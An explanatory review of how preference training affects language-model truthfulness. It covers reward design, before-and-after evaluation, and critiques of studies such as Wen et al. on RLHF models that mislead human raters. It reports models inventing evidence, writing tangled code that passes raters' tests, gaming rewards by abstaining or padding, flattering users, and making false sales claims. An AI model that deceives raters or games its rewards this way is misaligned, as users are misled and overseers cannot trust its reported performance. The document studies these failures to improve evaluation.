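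Lin and colleagues made that change because accurate examples can make a model less accurate. In a pilot, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer biographies written with the help of a search engine over its own. The share of correct facts in its biographies fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. The preferred biographies contained facts that the model didn't know, so it probably learned to state such details whether or not it knew them. When the model was instead trained to prefer the more accurate of two biographies it had written itself, the share rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. A rater can therefore correctly pick the more accurate answer and still teach the model to invent things. It is safer to compare answers that the model wrote under the conditions in which people will use it.

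FLAME's gains have been hard to reproduce. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained it for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the share of correct facts rose by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. The retrained model's answers to general prompts also won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model's, which contradicts the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without making answers less helpful. The team had to use their own reward models because Lin and colleagues never released theirs, and this may explain part of the difference.

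They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME and four newer methods and compared the results on the same tests. None made the model substantially more factual. FLAME's biographies contained fewer claims (23.5 instead of 27.6), but evidence supported about the same share of them (34% instead of 35%). Each result comes from a single training run that adjusted only a small set of added parameters, often with less training than the original paper used. Larger gains may still be possible, but these results are a good reason not to rely on the published ones.

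### Scoring correct claims as well as false ones

A model can satisfy a reward for few errors by saying less. Suppose it can give four answers to a question about the history of the Suez Canal, and that fact-checkers have settled every claim in them. The table scores the answers in four ways. The last two columns use the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, without its term for relevance:

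reward = F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ sets how much detail counts.

| Answer | Correct | False | Minus false claims | Correct − 3 × false | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Fuller | 11 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Long | 14 | 6 | −6 | −4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

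If the score counts only false claims, "I don't know" ties for first place and beats the fuller answer, which contains one error. Adding one point for each correct claim and subtracting three for each false one puts the fuller answer first. With these weights, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. In general, a penalty of k points sets the threshold at k / (k + 1). With λ at 0.1, by contrast, the long answer with six false claims beats the short one with none.

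The penalty can also depend on how serious the error is. If the fuller answer's one error is major and loses it ten points, its score drops to 1, below the short answer's. Scores also depend on how unsettled claims are treated. Suppose each error carries a three-point penalty and four of the fuller answer's 11 correct claims had been impossible to settle. Giving those four no points would leave the answer with a score of 4, while treating them as false would give it −8, worse than admitting ignorance. But if unsettled claims carry no penalty, a model can invent details that raters can't settle without losing points, so developers should monitor how many such claims it makes.

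A model can raise any of these scores by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of μ points for answers that an AI judge preferred to the starting model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

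| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against starting model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

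The reward for precision and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the least helpful answers. Adding the relevance bonus restored helpfulness when λ was 0.01, but only partly when λ was 0.1. Amatya and colleagues found almost no improvement when they tried the method with about a tenth of the original training. In their run, 36% of the method's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The run was too short to refute the published result.

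Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance needs similar care. KnowRL, another method they tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Four of their training runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of the time, although a run closer to the published procedure avoided this.

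KnowRL's released model shows how such a change can look like progress. On 500 difficult questions, its correct answers fell from nine before training to two after, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Accuracy was calculated only on the questions the model answered, and the share it declined had risen from 10% to 93%. Giving less credit for declining may not help, according to *KARL* (2026). Some training methods score each answer relative to the model's other attempts at the same question. If all the other attempts are wrong, declining scores higher than they do, however little credit it gets.

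People are too slow to score answers claim by claim during this kind of training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, and their software took less than five seconds per answer. At Niwa's rate of 34 minutes per answer, one person would need about 9,000 hours to check all 16,000.

Raters are more useful for checking the software. Two members of Amatya's team independently labeled 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged. Where the two agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A reward based on its verdicts would often penalize the model for claims that evidence supports, so a developer with a limited budget should have raters re-check rejected claims first.

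## Judging whether the trained model is more truthful

Improving the raters' verdicts and the reward doesn't guarantee a more truthful model. The reward model may learn little of what the raters found, or training may produce errors that are harder to spot. The developer therefore has to test the trained model itself. People's approval can't be the only measure, because the model has been trained to get it.

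### A before-and-after test

The test compares two versions of the same model, one saved just before preference training and one just after. Both answer the same prompts with the same settings and the same tools. If only the later version can search the web, the comparison measures the effect of web search as well as the effect of training.

Most prompts should resemble real use, but the developer should add some questions whose true answer will disappoint the user, such as whether a camera is waterproof when it isn't. Others should ask for something the model can't know, so that "I don't know" is the best answer.

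Fact-checkers then mark each claim as correct, wrong or unsettled, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. They shouldn't be the people who supplied the training labels, because they would mark as correct any misconception they had passed on to the model. Similarly, if a program supplied the reward during training, the claims have to be graded with a different check, because the model may have adapted to that program's mistakes.

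A second group, the readers, judges the same answers under ordinary conditions, with limited time and without the fact-checkers' notes. Comparing their verdicts with the fact-checkers' gives a false positive rate for each version.

The difference between the two versions shows the effect of preference training as a whole. To find out whether checking facts helped, the developer needs a third model, trained from the same starting point on the same pairs of answers, but with verdicts from raters who judged by reading alone. Otherwise the developer may attribute to fact-checking an improvement that any preference training would have produced. None of the studies cited here made that comparison.

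Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test more sensitive, but detecting a small gain still takes many prompts. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, there are 30 where only the earlier version makes a major error and 18 where only the later version does. The later version has 12 fewer answers with a major error, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 more to 26 fewer.

### Counts that disagree

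Preference training often makes answers longer, so the number of false claims can rise even as their share falls. For example, the average answer might have 3 false claims out of 20 before training and 5 out of 40 afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After | Better version |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| False claims per answer | 3 | 5 | Before |
| Share of claims that are false | 15% | 12.5% | After |
| Correct claims per answer | 17 | 35 | After |
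| Chance of an answer with no false claim | 3.9% | 0.5% | Before |

The last row assumes that errors are independent. The later version is better for someone who takes a single fact from the answer, but the earlier one is better for pasting the whole answer into a report. A developer who publishes only one of these figures can make the same training look like a success or a failure, depending on which one they choose.

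The share of false claims also depends on how the developer averages it. If one answer has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has 2 out of 38, pooling all the claims gives 7.5%, but averaging the two answers' shares gives 28%. Pooling gives long answers more weight. Either method is defensible, as long as the developer uses the same one for both versions.

Readers' verdicts show how often readers believe wrong answers, which none of these counts measure. Suppose training lowers the share of wrong answers from 20% to 16% but raises the share of wrong answers that readers accept from 40% to 60%. Although the model is now more accurate, wrong answers that readers believe rise from 8% of all answers (0.20 × 0.40) to 9.6% (0.16 × 0.60).

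### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind with human readers. The test used two tasks with known answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY reading questions, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of that size wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, which checks each program with about 34 tests on average.

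The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other had learned from ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

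They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 computing or engineering students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per argument, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Readers' error rate | False positive rate |
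|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting, 23.5 in the second and 18.3 in the third. In the first setting, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

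Raters judging arguments used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One argument cited made-up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and these persuaded a reader to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

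The programs changed in a similar way. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, so readers relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its reader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the reader's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

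The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per setting. If those verdicts were independent, the rough 95% interval is 11 to 38 points for the 24-point rise and 5 to 32 points for the 18-point rise. Readers also had only three minutes for each text, and the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, they might have caught more of the wrong arguments.

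The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show that an ordinary flawed reward would have the same effect, so it doesn't answer the main objection to the study.

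### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems in the study's code, which they found while trying to extend the study. The reward models for the question-answering task received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the text that the question was about. They could therefore reward a plausible argument but had almost no information about whether it was true.

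The model being trained didn't see the whole text either. The code kept fewer than 500 tokens of it, about a tenth of the average text. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the shortened texts still contained enough information to settle the question, and in 86% to 88% of cases they didn't. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would reach an accuracy of about

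0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.565

Some questions may be easier to guess than that, but correctness had little room to improve. The trained models apparently didn't distinguish between the answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They then repaired the version of the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both the reward model and the language model the full text. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

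Some of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than from better reading. The training curves in the paper's appendix start at 36%, which is worse than guessing between two answers, and early in training many responses ran out of space before giving an answer.

Another run, which used the new model but kept the old restrictions on the text, partly separated the causes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text made a large difference. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it didn't, so the newer model or the instruction to reason first must explain part of the change. Chandna and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test these two separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

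The critique reran only one of the three settings, and no people judged the results. A model that becomes more accurate may still become more persuasive when it is wrong. If, as a pessimistic guess, readers accepted 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases (0.28 × 0.70), compared with 24% before training (0.51 × 0.467). The gain in accuracy would slightly more than make up for the greater persuasiveness, but only a human study can show what would happen.

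The critique also applies less strongly to the programming result. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But most descriptions were complete, so the model could in principle write correct programs for them. Chandna and colleagues ran only small exploratory checks on this task.

Wen and colleagues dispute that these were errors. In their reply to the critique, they say they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long source. They also point out that cutting off long inputs is common in this kind of training, particularly at companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories. However, their paper didn't mention either choice and presented the setup as standard practice, so readers couldn't have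 known that the model had so little chance of finding the right answer.

Their first argument is stronger for factual questions than for reading comprehension. When someone asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, an ordinary reward model is given the question and the answer but no encyclopedia. It can recognise a false date only if it has learned the right one, which puts it in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the text. But a chatbot may well have learned the date, while the model in the experiment was usually missing the passage it needed.

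The finding that readers accepted more wrong answers from the trained models is still valid. Truncated inputs don't explain it, because the readers had the full text and could run the programs. But the study doesn't establish how often ordinary preference training has this effect, because its reward depended on plausibility and, at least in the reading task, the model usually had no way to be right. The repaired run suggests that the outcome can be much better when both the model and the reward have access to the evidence.

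### The choice of baseline

Older results from OpenAI look more favourable. Ouyang and colleagues found that on the TruthfulQA test, InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. But the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

TruthfulQA counts a refusal such as "I have no comment" as true, so researchers also report how many answers are informative. When the prompt told the models to give that reply if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to be truthful but uninformative, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence. That is an improvement for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, but the score for true answers alone would exaggerate the improvement.

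InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3 when working from supplied texts (21% against 41%), but the comparison needs a closer look because OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in two stages, first on answers people had written and then on people's rankings of answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post about the same models, gives separate figures for each stage, though they differ slightly from the paper's.

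| Model | Answers with made-up information |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| After training on written answers | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after training on rankings as well | 17.2% |

The first stage of InstructGPT's training removed most of the made-up information, and the second, preference training, brought some of it back. InstructGPT made up information less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the model just before preference training. The comparison with that earlier model shows the effect of raters' rankings.

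This still doesn't prove that raters rewarded made-up information. OpenAI's contractors marked whether each answer contained any, so longer answers had more chances to be marked. The post combines results from models of different sizes, and OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. Measuring the share of claims that were false would have helped to separate these explanations.

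WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing system, was also more truthful than GPT-3. Its best version answered 75% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 54% both truthfully and informatively. But WebGPT could look things up, which GPT-3 couldn't, and the best version also generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Because of these other differences, the result doesn't show how much the raters contributed.

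### Assertive models and satisfied users

If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should make models more assertive, and there is tentative evidence that it does. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive people thought an answer was and how highly others rated its overall quality. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, especially Cohere's Command 52B.

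That comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because the two companies used different data and models of different sizes, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though by a different method. Llama 2's answers weren't always assertive, either. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and suggested buying some instead, but when told to sound authoritative, it gave the recipe with great enthusiasm. RLHF may therefore have made the model better at adopting whatever tone the prompt called for. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent starting models. One encouraging finding from Command's results is that raters can rate a model highly even when its answers don't sound especially confident.

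Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared the same model before and after training. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. A shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B answered customers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Depending on the case, the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or had no information about it.

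| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, then before training the data supported 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature, and afterwards only 39%. The test needs to include questions whose correct answers are disappointing, because a developer who tested only products that have the feature would have seen accuracy rise from 87.5% to 97.8% and noticed nothing wrong.

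When the researchers put the same points to the model as multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it gave to the options stayed largely intact, while its statements to customers followed them much less closely. This suggests the model hadn't simply lost track of the facts, though such probabilities are only a rough guide to what a small model has retained. A model could therefore do well on an exam-style test of facts and still mislead users in conversation.

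No human raters took part in the training. The models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and chose the conversation it preferred. It chose before learning whether the product was suitable and without seeing the product data, so the reward measured immediate satisfaction. This is a useful model of a rater who judges by reading alone, but it provides little evidence about how a rater with clear instructions, time and sources would judge.

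The false sales claims also didn't spread to everything else. On TrustLLM, a set of general tests, the model's average score for avoiding false content was 0.44 before training and 0.43 after. In a broader set of advice scenarios, an AI judge found unverified claims about 9 percentage points more often after training, a much smaller change than in the shop. People who made similar judgments often disagreed.

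The result of the earlier paper's human study matters for how to run the readers' part of the test. Two hundred people each shopped with one of two assistants. One was trained on the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the other on the customer's satisfaction after it had learned more about what it had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
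|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the assistants apart until they learned whether the product met their needs, so a developer who had collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer either one. The second assistant was like a model whose raters had looked up the answer, and this didn't make it less popular. This comparison of two trained models doesn't show how either differed from the model they started from. Both assistants also sold from the same kind of invented catalogue.

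In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward for user satisfaction, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. Before the release, results from automatic tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

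Those ratings came from users, who had no guidelines and no duty to check anything. The case shows what rewarding a model for pleasing people can do, but it isn't evidence that training on ratings from instructed raters has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows much about training on feedback from paid annotators.

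### When tests reward guessing

Models may also state falsehoods for reasons that have little to do with raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear only once or never in the training text and can't be worked out from a general pattern, so a model that always answers will get some of them wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

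OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the order reverses when

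22 − 26k > 24 − 75k

which is true for any k above about 0.04. Even a tiny penalty for errors would change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions, so that a model can decline when it is too unsure.

Guessing and pleasing raters can both reduce admissions of ignorance, so we can't tell from a fall in abstentions which is responsible. Guessing would explain wrong answers where the model lacks the information. It wouldn't explain why the shopping assistant made false statements 67.9% of the time about products whose data it had been given. Nor would it explain why readers found wrong arguments more convincing after training, when about as many arguments were wrong as before.

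The shopping experiment also shows that test scores aren't the only thing that can encourage guessing. The only pressure on the assistant came from simulated customers, yet when it had no information about a feature, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. In a real model, raters and test scores probably both encourage guessing. A developer can estimate the effect of each by training one copy with better-informed raters and another with a penalty for wrong answers on automatic tests, then giving both copies the before-and-after test.

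### What published figures can settle

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes include factuality results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes models that OpenAI has since replaced, reported errors both per claim and per answer. With web access, the reasoning version had a 65% lower share of false claims than its predecessor, o3, and 78% fewer answers with a major error. Answer length can't explain the result because both measures improved.

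Even such a clear result is not evidence about the effect of raters, because the two models differed in their original training data, their later training and probably much else. Developers rarely disclose how much of that later training still depends on people's comparisons and how much on automatic checks, and the share probably differs between subjects. A model may learn arithmetic almost entirely from automatic checks but learn to answer questions about medieval history partly from people's preferences.

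Outsiders therefore can't tell from two successive releases whether better rating made a model more truthful. The developer can, by comparing the versions from just before and just after preference training. For others to use the result, the developer would need to publish, for both versions, the number of false claims per answer, the share of claims that were false, how often the model abstained, and the readers' false positive rate. It would also need to publish what the raters were told to check.
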